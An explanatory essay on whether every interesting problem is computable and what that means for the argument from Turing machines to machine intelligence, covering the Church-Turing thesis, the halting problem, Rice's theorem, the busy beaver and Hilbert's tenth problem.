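# Is every interesting problem computable, and does the argument from Turing machines to machine intelligence need it to be?

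## The argument from Turing machines to machine intelligence

A Turing machine is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on an unbounded tape by following a finite table of rules. The English mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1936, in order to settle a question in logic, and it has since become the standard model of what a computer can do. One argument for the possibility of artificial intelligence begins with these machines. Turing showed that a single one of them, the universal Turing machine, can do the work of all the others. If intelligence takes nothing beyond work of that sort, then a machine with the right program can be intelligent. In numbered steps:

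1. One machine, the universal Turing machine, can run any program.
2. A program exists for whatever a person can do by following definite rules. (This is the Church-Turing thesis.)
3. Definite rules are enough to solve every interesting problem.
4. Being intelligent is solving such problems.
5. Therefore a machine can be intelligent.

The steps are not equally certain. Step 1 is a theorem. Step 2 is a thesis that nearly all logicians accept, but nobody has proved it to general satisfaction. Step 3 is a sweeping claim about problems, and it can seem more certain than it is because step 1 is proven. Step 4 is a claim about what intelligence is.

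A problem here means a family of questions of one form, usually infinite, and an instance is one question in the family. Adding two whole numbers is a problem, and "what is 3 + 4?" is an instance of it. A problem is computable if one Turing machine gives the right answer to every instance and then stops. The requirement that one machine handle every instance matters because some machine trivially answers any single yes-or-no question correctly. Either the machine that always prints "yes" or the machine that always prints "no" is right, even if nobody knows which. Computability is a serious question only when a problem has infinitely many instances. An interesting problem is one that people want solved for reasons other than its place in the theory of computation.

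### How the machines work

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine simple enough to run by hand. It has two internal states, 1 and 2, and starts in state 1 on a blank tape, where a blank square counts as 0. It uses two rules. If it reads 0 in state 1, it writes 0, moves one square right and switches to state 2. If it reads 0 in state 2, it writes 1, moves one square right and switches back to state 1.

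| Step | State | Reads | Writes | Next state | Tape so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 01 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 010 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0101 |

The machine goes on like this for ever. (Its full table has two more rules, for what to do on reading a 1, but on a blank tape it never meets one.)

The same entry describes a slightly larger machine that adds two numbers. It represents a number n by a row of n + 1 ones, so 3 + 4 is written as four ones, a 0, and five ones. The machine erases the leftmost 1, replaces the 0 between the rows with a 1, goes back to erase one more 1 from the left, and stops. This leaves eight ones, which represent 7. Addition is computable because the same few rules work for any pair of numbers.

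A universal machine has its own fixed table of rules and takes another machine's table as part of its input. Each rule of the alternating machine above consists of five items: the present state, the symbol read, the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The two rules, written in that order, are 1 0 0 R 2 and 2 0 1 R 1, and these ten characters can be stored on a tape like any other data. The universal machine also keeps on its tape a copy of the other machine's tape, a mark at the square that machine is reading, and a note of that machine's state. To imitate one step, it finds the rule that begins with the noted state and the marked symbol, writes the symbol the rule prescribes, moves the mark and updates the note. It then repeats the process for the next step. The same universal machine can add if its tape contains the rules for addition instead of these two.

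A universal machine can imitate machines far larger than itself because it only has to follow a description of them. The mathematician John von Neumann raised the worry that their size would make this impossible in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture of September 1948, and thought the answer simple. He found following a description no more mysterious than reading a dictionary and a grammar and following their instructions. A more complicated machine needs a longer description, but the universal machine doesn't have to change.

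A real computer is roughly a universal Turing machine with finite memory. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing put the number of possible states of the computer then working at Manchester at about 2 to the power of 165,000. He saw no theoretical difficulty in an unlimited store, because one can imagine engineers adding more whenever it is needed. The definition of computability allows any amount of memory and time, so a proof that no Turing machine can solve a problem applies to every computer anyone could build on this model. But a real computer may still be unable to solve a problem that some Turing machine can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply. Computable problems are called intractable if, as the instances grow, they need more time or memory than any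 real machine could have. The "can" in step 5 therefore means "can in principle", unless somebody adds an argument about resources.

### The Church-Turing thesis

In 1936 a computer was a person who calculated by rote, and businesses, government offices and research establishments employed thousands of them. The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church arrived at independently, is about what such a clerk could work out with unlimited time and paper. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can work out by what logicians call an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for such a method. It consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it produces the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error; a human being could carry it out, at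 least in principle, with only paper and pencil; and it requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

The fourth condition matters most for an argument about intelligence, because it limits the thesis to work that requires no ingenuity. The thesis doesn't settle whether ingenuity itself can be reduced to rules, so it is a mistake to read it as showing that the mind is computable. The argument relies on step 3 to show that.

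Within its own limits, the thesis has unusually good evidence behind it. One part of the evidence is that definitions that look nothing alike pick out the same functions. Church proposed to identify what a person can effectively calculate with what can be defined in his lambda calculus, a system that works by repeated substitution, or equivalently with the recursive functions, a class that had grown out of earlier work in logic and arithmetic. Turing proposed his machines. Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the lambda calculus and the recursive definitions give the same functions of the positive integers, and Turing proved that his machines compute exactly those functions. Emil Post, Andrei Markov and others later reached the same class by quite different routes. The other part is that every effectively calculable function that anyone has examined has turned out to be computable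 by a Turing machine.

Agreement of this kind is impressive but not conclusive. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error shared by all the definitions, and there is a precedent for getting the boundary wrong. In the 1920s one might have hoped that a narrower class, the primitive recursive functions, included everything calculable. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function outside that class that a person can calculate by rule. Church reported that Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel seems to have accepted the thesis only when he saw Turing's argument for it, which does not depend on agreement among definitions.

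Turing looked at what a clerk does when calculating. The clerk writes symbols on squared paper and can tell apart only finitely many kinds of symbol. The clerk can take in only a limited number of squares at once and can shift attention only a limited distance to new ones. What the clerk does next depends on the symbols in view and on the clerk's state of mind, and the description needs only finitely many states of mind. Complicated operations break down into elementary ones that each alter at most one symbol.

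A machine can do whatever the clerk does if its head scans B squares at once and moves up to L squares at a time, and it has one internal state for each of the clerk's states of mind. An ordinary Turing machine scans one square and moves one square at a time, but it can simulate the larger head by taking more steps, so it can do the clerk's work too.

Turing showed that the argument can do without states of mind, which might seem much richer than settings of levers and wheels. Suppose the clerk does only one step at a sitting and, before leaving the desk, writes a note explaining how to continue. The note has to contain everything that bears on the next step, so the note and the symbols on the paper together determine the course of the calculation, with no need to mention a state of mind. Gödel objected many years later that the mind is constantly developing, so the number of its distinguishable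 states may grow without limit. This objection has some force against a claim about a mind over a lifetime of learning, but much less against a claim about a clerk with a fixed book of rules, which is all Turing needed in 1936. Turing thought that such claims could not be proved, and placed a close relative of the thesis "between a theorem and a definition".

The physical Church-Turing thesis is the stronger claim that no physical process computes anything a Turing machine cannot. Whether it is true depends on the laws of physics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open and unaffected by Church's and Turing's arguments.

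### Versions of the argument

Turing's own version of the argument does not need step 3. In his 1950 paper, he replaced the question whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. A discrete-state machine moves by jumps between distinct states, and a table of those jumps describes it completely. Digital computers are universal in the sense that one with enough storage and speed can work out from the table what any such machine would do next, and so can take its place in the game without the interrogator noticing. The question whether any discrete-state machine could play well therefore reduces to whether one particular computer could, given adequate storage, speed and a suitable program.

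This is a reduction, and it leaves open whether the answer is yes. Turing supported a yes with a forecast. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

The following year, Turing (1951) came closer to a complete argument in a talk on the BBC Third Programme, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He reasoned that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, then so does a digital computer, because it can be programmed to calculate what that machine would do and print the same answers. If real brains are a sort of machine, it follows that a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Turing then went through the assumptions that a critic could reasonably deny. The brain's behaviour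 must be predictable by calculation, at least in principle, and the physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy rules this out. The computer must be fast enough and have enough storage, probably at least a hundred times as much as the Manchester machine had. Somebody must also find the program, and Turing agreed with the sceptics that this was not yet possible. He compared the task to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to write.

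Von Neumann started from behaviour and from a theorem about networks of idealised neurons. Each neuron fires if enough of its excitatory inputs and none of its inhibitory inputs are active. As von Neumann presented the theorem, a finite network can realise anything that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. So if a critic fully describes a specific human capacity that they claim no mechanism could have, they have supplied the means of building it. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), who discovered the theorem, stated it more cautiously in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, promising a network only for logical expressions "satisfying certain conditions".

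Von Neumann himself doubted how far the result applied. The network might be too large to fit inside any organism. More seriously, he was unsure whether anyone could put the whole of a person's behaviour into words, even if each part could be described separately. A description of what it is to recognise a triangle, for example, grows as it is extended to triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their sides, and triangles suggested only by shading. Recognising triangles is itself a tiny part of the general ability to see that one shape resembles another. He suspected that the simplest description of that ability might be the wiring diagram of the visual brain itself. In that case the theorem would still be true, but it would not help anyone build a machine with that ability.

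The German physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker later turned the same thought into a challenge. He asked for a clear description of an action that a machine cannot simulate. If someone gave him one, he would use it as instructions for building a machine that performs the action. If they could not, they had not said what the action was. Olszewski (2024), in *The Limits of Computer Science. Weizsäcker's Argument*, divides this argument into two premises, that every human action has a description in a language people share and that any such description can be converted into one a machine can use. He also points out that a more cautious reading yields a weaker conclusion, that any given action either can be simulated or cannot be described.

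The trouble is that "describe" can mean two things. One can describe a task by specifying which answers are right or by giving a procedure for reaching them. Olszewski uses Church's terms for the two, extension and intension, and only a description of the second kind gives instructions for building a machine. For example, the halting function has the value 1 for a Turing machine that eventually stops and 0 for one that runs forever. This describes the function completely and unambiguously, but no Turing machine computes it. If Weizsäcker meant a procedure, as Olszewski thinks most likely, then the step from description to machine is fairly safe, but it is no longer obvious that every human action has a description. Weizsäcker's own example was the creation of concepts, which people do without being able to state how.

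The founders of artificial intelligence assumed what Weizsäcker tried to argue for. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can, in principle, be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, quotes the conjecture and defends a similar one. On his view, artificial intelligence is the study of whether, and how far, cognition is computable. Only a logical or mathematical argument could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and no such argument has won general acceptance. This puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, but it does not establish the conjecture. Rapaport concludes only that no known logical or mathematical reason rules it out.

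The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, presented nearly the whole argument as the Church-Turing thesis. The negative side of his thesis is that human thought cannot solve any problem that is beyond all theoretical means of computation. The positive side is that if people can solve a problem or engage in some intelligent activity, then it is ultimately possible to construct machines that perform in the same way. For problems, the two sides are nearly the same claim, since if people can solve nothing that machines cannot, then some machine can solve whatever people solve. The positive side also covers intelligent activities that are not obviously problems, and adds that the machines can ultimately be built. Neither side is what Church and Turing put forward in 1936, because both leave out the clerk and the condition that the work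 should need no insight. Kurzweil did label the result a conjecture and not part of mathematics, which some others who argued from the thesis failed to do. The argument is still in use, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a version in December 2025 about what a single system could learn.

### The broad premise and the narrow premise

Kurzweil accepted that some problems have definite answers that no computation will ever find, but he still held that machines can do what people do. These views are consistent because step 3 can use either of two premises. The broad premise is that every interesting problem is computable, and the narrow premise is that whatever people do when they act intelligently is computable. With the narrow premise, step 4 becomes the claim that a machine that does what people do when they act intelligently is itself intelligent, and the conclusion stays the same.

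The arguments in Turing's radio talk and on Kurzweil's positive side need only something like the narrow premise. That premise also fits better with any sensible account of intelligence, because no human would count as intelligent if intelligence meant being able to solve every interesting problem. The more ambitious conclusion that machines can solve every interesting problem does need the broad premise.

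A counterexample to the broad premise would be a problem that people want solved, for its own sake or for its uses, and that provably no Turing machine can answer correctly in every instance. The halting function is provably uncomputable, but whether people want it solved for either reason is disputed. A counterexample need not be a problem that people can solve, and if they cannot answer every instance either, it does not refute the narrow premise. A problem does not refute either premise merely because it is intractable or because no existing program can solve it.

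A counterexample to the narrow premise would have to be something that people do and no Turing machine could do. The clearest case would be a person with a reliable method for answering every instance of an uncomputable problem. If that problem were interesting, both premises would be false. The narrow premise could also be false on its own, if some part of intelligent behaviour were uncomputable but did not help to answer any question that has right and wrong answers.

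Observation alone could hardly establish a case against the narrow premise. If a mathematician said correctly, for each of a million Turing machines, whether it would ever stop, a program with a million stored answers could do the same. No finite record of right answers could show that somebody had solved one of Turing's unsolvable problems, so Kurzweil's remark that nobody has yet solved one, or at least proved that they have, is weak evidence. A case against the premise has to concern how people arrive at their answers. It might be a proof that human understanding goes beyond every fixed set of rules, or the discovery of a process in the brain that no Turing machine can reproduce.

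## Deciding whether a program will stop

The best-known uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will stop on a given input or run forever. Rapaport says an argument against computable cognition would have to meet the standard set by this problem, because logicians generally accept the proof that no program solves it.

### The proof

The theorem goes back to Turing's paper of 1936. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker. It takes the text of any program together with any input, prints either "halts" or "runs forever", and is always right. Anyone who has the checker can use it to build a second program, D, which takes the text of a program as its input and works as follows:

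1. D runs the checker on that text, using the text both as the program and as the input.
2. If the checker prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If the checker prints "runs forever", D stops.

D can take its own text as input. If D then stops, the checker must have wrongly printed "runs forever". If D runs forever, the checker must have wrongly printed "halts". D has to do one or the other, so no perfect checker can exist.

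A program can take its own text as input. For example, a program that counts letters can count the letters in its own source code. *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (2026) traces the self-reference in Turing's proof, and in an earlier proof of Gödel's, to the ancient liar paradox, "this statement is false". The contradiction in D shows that the checker does not exist, so D leaves no puzzle about truth, unlike the liar sentence.

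For any program offered as a halting checker, the proof gives a program and input on which that checker gives a wrong answer or no answer. A better checker may handle that case, but it will fail on another. It is easy to confirm that a program halts, since a universal machine can run it and print "halts" if it stops. Confirming that a program never stops is harder, because we can't tell by waiting whether it will run forever or just needs more time.

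### Counting programs and functions

An older style of argument shows that uncomputable functions exist without describing one. A program is a finite text in a finite alphabet, so one can list all programs, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. But no list can contain all the functions from whole numbers to whole numbers. Suppose f1, f2, f3 and so on were a complete list, and let g be the function whose value at n is one more than the nth function's value at n. Then g differs from f1 at 1, from f2 at 2, and so on, which means g is not on the list and the list was not complete. There are therefore more functions than programs, and in a precise sense nearly all functions are uncomputable.

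The counting argument alone does little to weaken the broad premise. Like programs, the questions that people can state in a given language are finite texts, so they can be listed too. Every function that anyone could describe might still be computable, and the rest might be infinite tables of values with no pattern, which nobody could want. The halting proof rules this out by showing that a problem that takes one sentence to describe is uncomputable.

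### Rice's theorem and checking software

Rice's theorem extends the result about halting to most of what a user might want to know about a program. If a property depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

For example, suppose that a checker could decide whether any program adds correctly. To find out whether a program P stops on an input x, we could write a new program Q that takes two numbers, runs P on x, ignores the result, and then prints their sum. If P stops on x, Q adds correctly. If P does not stop, Q never prints a sum. The checker would therefore let us decide whether P stops on x, which no program can do in every case. The same construction works if Q prints a secret password instead of a sum, so no program can decide in general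 whether software will leak the password.

The theorem does not cover every question about programs. One can easily read a program's text to check whether it contains a certain instruction, or run the program for a thousand steps to see whether it stops by then.

Every automatic checker of program behaviour therefore has limits. It may leave some programs undecided, raise false alarms about correct programs, or restrict what programmers can write. Coq, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer, accepts only functions that pass an automatic test guaranteeing that they stop. The test also rejects some functions that would stop. A programmer can still prove that a particular program is correct, because Rice's theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs.

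### Single questions and infinite families

Only an infinite family of questions can be uncomputable. Any single yes-or-no question is computable, because either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" answers it correctly. The same is true of any finite list of such questions. For ten questions, there are 1,024 possible lists of answers, and a program that prints the right list answers them all.

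Even an infinite family of questions can be computable when nobody knows which program computes it. Let f(n) be 1 if the decimal expansion of pi contains a run of at least n fives, and 0 otherwise. Either there are runs of every length, in which case f(n) is always 1, or there is a longest run, in which case f(n) is 1 up to that length and 0 afterwards. In either case a very short program computes f, but nobody knows which program it is.

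Some famous questions in mathematics are single instances of the halting problem. Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A machine can test these even numbers in turn and stop if it finds one that is not such a sum, so the conjecture is true if and only if the machine runs forever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this machine with only 25 states, whose construction a proof checker has verified.

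The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the number of primes can differ from a certain estimate, can be treated the same way because it is equivalent to a statement that a machine can test case by case. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built a machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false. Joseph Shunia presented such a machine with 120 states in September 2026, according to *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's newsletter on research into small Turing machines.

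Shunia's machine does not halt, since the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the hypothesis two months later, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Running the machine would therefore never have settled the question. The question was already computable before the proof, because the trivial program that prints "no" would have given the right answer even in 1859. The proof showed which trivial program was right.

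The broad premise is true but uninformative for single questions. The Riemann hypothesis is computable for the same reason that "is 7 prime?" is computable, and this doesn't show how a machine might find the answer. The premise is informative only for infinite families of questions. It is true for some families, such as addition, but false for the family of all halting questions, provided that the halting problem counts as interesting.

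### The busy beaver

The busy beaver problem gives a measure of how far solvers can get with a problem that no program solves completely. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced it as a game, asking how long a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can run before it stops if it starts on a blank tape. S(n), the longest run among the machines that stop, is a definite number for every n because there are only finitely many machines of each size.

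A program that computed S for every n would solve the halting problem. To find out whether a machine with n states stops when started on a blank tape, one would compute S(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it was still running after that, it would never stop. The same method would work for a machine given an input, since one can build another machine that first writes the input on a blank tape and then carries on as the original would. An upper bound on S(n) would work as well as the exact value, so no computable function can stay above S.

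Individual values are a different matter, and researchers have proved five of them:

| States | Longest halting run, in steps | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Radó, 1962 |
| 2 | 6 | Radó, 1962 |
| 3 | 21 | Shen Lin and Radó, 1965 |
| 4 | 107 | Allen Brady, 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | The bbchallenge collaboration, 2024 |

Experts repeatedly underestimated what was possible. Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present" in 1963. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps in 1989, and the next year Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it was the winner. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) explains that, besides finding a long-running machine, one must prove that every other machine of the same size either halts no later or never halts.

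Tristan Stérin set up the website bbchallenge.org in 2022 to organise this work for five states. Most people who joined had no academic affiliation. There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state machines, but many differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never use. Leaving out such duplicates reduced the number to 181,385,789.

The collaborators then wrote deciders, programs that each determine whether machines in a large class halt and leave the others undecided. An easy case is the machine that writes 0101... forever. Every two steps it returns to the same state with only blank tape ahead, so it can only repeat itself. For less regular machines, most of the deciders look for a set of configurations, where a configuration consists of the machine's state, head position and tape contents. The set must include the starting configuration and contain no halting configuration,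 and no step may lead out of it. Finding such a set proves that the machine never stops, even if nobody can say exactly what it will do.

The deciders left thirteen machines unresolved, and collaborators had to prove individually that each runs forever. One of the thirteen settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps.

In the spring of 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a proof of the whole result in Coq, which checks the argument for each of the 181,385,789 machines. According to Blanchard and colleagues, anyone who trusts Coq needs to examine only a 121-line file containing the definitions and the statement of the theorem. In July 2026, contributors finished translating the proof into Lean, a second proof checker, with Claude's help on all but two of the machines, as BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) recorded that month.

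The current six-state champion, which mxdys found in June 2025, runs for more steps than a tower of tens (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of tens. The height of that second tower is a third tower, a little over eight tens high. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 machines that nobody had settled by 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. The list had 964 entries in early September, and AI solvers did much of the work of shortening it.

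Some of the remaining machines look far harder to settle than the rest. One of them, Antihydra, encodes a question about a sequence that starts from 8. Each even number x is followed by 3x/2, and each odd number x by (3x − 1)/2, so the sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If the sequence behaves like a random one, the probability that this ever happens is less than 1 in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that it never does. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously hard problem about a similar rule. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they acknowledge that such predictions have often been wrong.

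As n grows, any system of axioms eventually fails to prove the value of S(n), provided that a program can list the axioms and the system's theorems about numbers are true. Otherwise a program could compute S by going through all possible proofs until it found one that established the value it needed, and no program computes S. For Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics, BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* puts the first failure between 6 and 215 states.

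The upper figure comes from a machine that searches all proofs in set theory and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Gödel showed that if set theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. It therefore cannot prove the value of S(215) either, because it could then prove that the machine runs forever by checking that the machine is still running after S(215) steps.

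Yedidia and Aaronson built the first machine of this type in 2016, with 7,910 states. The smallest known machine had 432 states until October 2026, when the record fell to 335, 254, 230 and finally 215 within ten days, the last three with help from AI models. Aaronson had conjectured that 20 states would be enough. After seeing how long six-state machines can run, he wrote in a discussion of *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should probably lower any earlier guess.

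S(215) is still a single number, and some program prints it. Set theory cannot prove which program that is.

### Is the halting problem contrived, and can people solve it?

The halting problem is interesting even though, as a defender of the broad premise might point out, nobody needs to know what D does with its own text. People wanted it solved, as part of a larger problem, before anyone had formulated it. The mathematician David Hilbert hoped for an algorithm that would decide whether any mathematical statement is true. "This program stops on this input" is a mathematical statement, so Hilbert's algorithm would also have solved the halting problem and therefore cannot exist. Rice's theorem also rules out a fully reliable test for faulty software, which engineers would like for practical reasons.

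Uncomputability also appears in research on learning. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) concerns learners that see examples from an unknown language and must eventually produce new, correct examples. The paper proves that, for several versions of this problem, there is no computable bound on how many examples are enough. With such a bound, one could compute how long to simulate a Turing machine before concluding that it will never halt.

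A better objection is that real computers have finite memory. A computer with k possible states that runs for more than k steps without outside input must have been in some state twice, so it will repeat itself forever. The halting problem for any particular computer is therefore computable. But even the Manchester computer had far too many possible states for this method to be practical, and the problem is intractable in general. The objection also doesn't help with Goldbach's conjecture, which is about all even numbers, not only those that fit in some computer's memory.

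Engineers rarely need a checker for every possible program. Most would be satisfied with one that handles the programs they actually write, and the success of the five-state deciders shows how much a collection of partial methods can do. The failure of the broad premise therefore matters less in practice. The premise is still false, though, because it covers every interesting problem and a universal checker would still be worth having.

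The other common reply is that people are no better at the halting problem than machines. This seems to be right, although some philosophers use the busy beaver to argue that minds can do more than machines. People found the thirteen individual proofs in the five-state case after rules had failed, but each proof is a finite text that Coq can check, so a program that generated every possible Coq proof in order of length would eventually have found all thirteen. That would have taken absurdly long, so people were clearly faster than blind search, but they didn't find an answer that no machine could reach. The six-state case gives no sign of such an answer either, since neither people nor AI systems have so far settled whether Antihydra halts.

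This second reply protects only the narrow premise. One could rescue the broad premise by calling a problem interesting only if people can solve it, but then it would add little to the narrow one. That definition would also imply that Hilbert's question was never interesting, even though trying to answer it led Turing to describe his machines.

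## Deciding whether an equation has whole-number solutions

In 1900, 36 years before Turing described his machines, Hilbert published a list of 23 mathematical problems. The tenth asked for a process that determines, in a finite number of operations, whether a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, including negative ones. A polynomial equation combines its unknowns and fixed whole numbers by addition, subtraction and multiplication. Fermat, Euler and Lagrange had found methods for special kinds of these equations, and Hilbert hoped for one method that would work for all of them, but no such method exists. The tenth problem is therefore a natural counterexample to the complaint that uncomputable problems are artificial, because mathematicians wanted it solved before anyone had defined computability.

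### Three equations

The equations x³ + y³ + z³ = 43, x³ + y³ + z³ = 41 and x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 look almost the same but differ greatly in difficulty. The first is easy to solve, since 2³ + 2³ + 3³ = 8 + 8 + 27 = 43.

The equation with 41 has no solution, and we can prove this with remainders instead of checking infinitely many candidates. The cube of any whole number leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9. A sum of three cubes therefore never leaves a remainder of 4 or 5, but 41 leaves 5.

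It does not rule out 42, which leaves 6. Trying small numbers doesn't help either. A large-scale computer search found a solution in 2019:

- x = −80,538,738,812,075,974
- y = 80,435,758,145,817,515
- z = 12,602,123,297,335,631

Anyone can check this solution by multiplication. Before 2019, though, nobody could tell from the failed searches whether the equation had no solution or had one just beyond the range searched.

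A simple program can search for whole-number solutions to any polynomial equation. It tries all combinations of whole numbers between −1 and 1, then all those between −2 and 2, and so on. If there is a solution, the program eventually finds it, although to write 42 as a sum of three cubes it would have had to try about 4 × 10^51 combinations. If there is no solution, the program runs forever. Searching can therefore show that an equation has a solution but not that it has none, just as running a program can show that it stops but not that it never will.

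Search could also show that an equation has no solution if we knew how far to search. If we could calculate, for any equation, a bound on the size of its smallest solution, if it has one, we could search up to that bound and answer no if we found nothing. Mathematicians have found such bounds for some kinds of equation, but no computable bound works for all equations.

### How an equation can imitate a program

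In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that Hilbert's process does not exist, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. The proof concerns listable sets. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, calls a set of numbers listable if some program, left running forever, prints exactly its members.

An equation can define a set of numbers if one of its letters, a, stands for a number we supply. For example, a = (x + 2)(y + 2) has a solution in non-negative whole numbers x and y exactly when a is composite (a product of two smaller positive whole numbers). Hilbert's problem also allows negative solutions, but Lagrange proved that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares of whole numbers. Replacing x and y with sums of four squares therefore gives an equation in eight unknowns that has a whole-number solution exactly when a is composite.

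Any set that an equation picks out in this way is listable, because a program can search for solutions for each value of a in turn, returning repeatedly to each value with a larger range. Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich proved the surprising converse, that for every listable set, some polynomial equation picks it out.

The programs that stop form a listable set. We can list them by numbering all programs and, in round N, running each of the first N programs for N steps and printing the numbers of those that have stopped. By the theorem, there is a polynomial equation with a parameter a that has a whole-number solution exactly when program number a stops. If Hilbert's process existed, we could substitute any program's number for a and use the process to find out whether that program stops. No method can do this for every program, so Hilbert's process cannot exist.

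Later versions of the proof construct the equation by encoding a program's run. If a program stops, its run has a finite record of the memory's contents at each step, which can be written as the digits of a few very large numbers. Equations can express the condition that each step follows from the previous one by the program's rules, since multiplying by a power of the base shifts digits along. A solution to these equations is then a complete record of a run that stops. The equations can be combined into one by moving everything to one side of each, squaring and adding, because a sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero.

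But the length of the record depends on how long the program runs, so the equations need terms such as 2^t, where t is unknown. Polynomial equations don't allow unknown exponents. By 1960 Davis, Putnam and Robinson had proved the theorem for equations that do allow them. The proof for polynomial equations still needed a polynomial equation that picks out the pairs of numbers t and 2^t. According to *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, this problem stayed open for 20 years, and many mathematicians doubted that such an equation existed. Matiyasevich found one for the Fibonacci numbers, which also grow exponentially, and this was enough to complete the proof.

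Later authors simplified the argument by using Pell equations, such as x² − 3y² = 1. The positive values of y that solve this equation are 1, 4, 15, 56, 209, 780, 2,911, 10,864 and so on. Each is nearly four times the one before, so an entry's position in the list behaves like an exponent. The problem is to describe that position using only polynomials. If the square of one entry divides another entry, then the first entry also divides the second one's position. For example, 4² divides 10,864, the eighth entry, and 4 divides 8. A polynomial equation can express that u divides v, by stating that ut = v for some whole number t, so polynomial equations about the entries can give information about an exponent.

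The same equation works for every program, and only the value of *a* changes, so the problem is uncomputable even when the number of unknowns is fixed. Sun (2026) reports in *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals* that nine unknowns are enough, down from eleven in Sun's earlier work.

Allowing proofs does not remove the difference between yes and no answers. If an equation has a solution, writing the solution down proves it. But Poonen shows that, if set theory is consistent and its theorems about whole numbers are true, one could in principle write down a particular equation that has no solution, even though set theory cannot prove that it has none. Whether mathematicians can recognise such truths by other means is a separate question.

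### Equations that a program can decide

The theorem rules out a single method for all equations, but there are methods for large classes of them. With one unknown, there are only finitely many candidates to check. For example, x³ − 4x = 15 can be written as x(x² − 4) = 15, so any whole-number solution must divide 15. That leaves 1, 3, 5, 15 and their negatives, and 3 works.

A linear equation, in which no unknown is multiplied by itself or another unknown, has a whole-number solution exactly when the largest number that divides all its coefficients also divides the constant. For example, 6x + 9y = 21 has the solution x = 2, y = 1, but 6x + 9y = 20 has none because 6x + 9y is always a multiple of 3.

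There is also a method for quadratic equations, those of degree two, with any number of unknowns. Even the smallest solution can be large. The smallest solution of x² − 61y² = 1 in positive whole numbers has x = 1,766,319,049.

Weisstein notes in *Diophantine Equation* that no general method exists for equations of degree four. Any polynomial equation can be turned into a system of quadratic equations by replacing products with new unknowns, such as u = xy, and adding the squares of those equations gives a single equation of degree four. The degree-four result does not cover equations of degree three, such as those about sums of three cubes. If one limits the number of unknowns instead of the degree, mathematicians widely believe that a method exists for two unknowns, but none exists for nine.

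### Other kinds of number

The answer also depends on which numbers count as solutions. The logician Alfred Tarski discovered a method that decides whether any polynomial equation has a solution in the real numbers. Whole numbers are harder because they have gaps between them, which also makes them suitable for recording the separate steps of a program.

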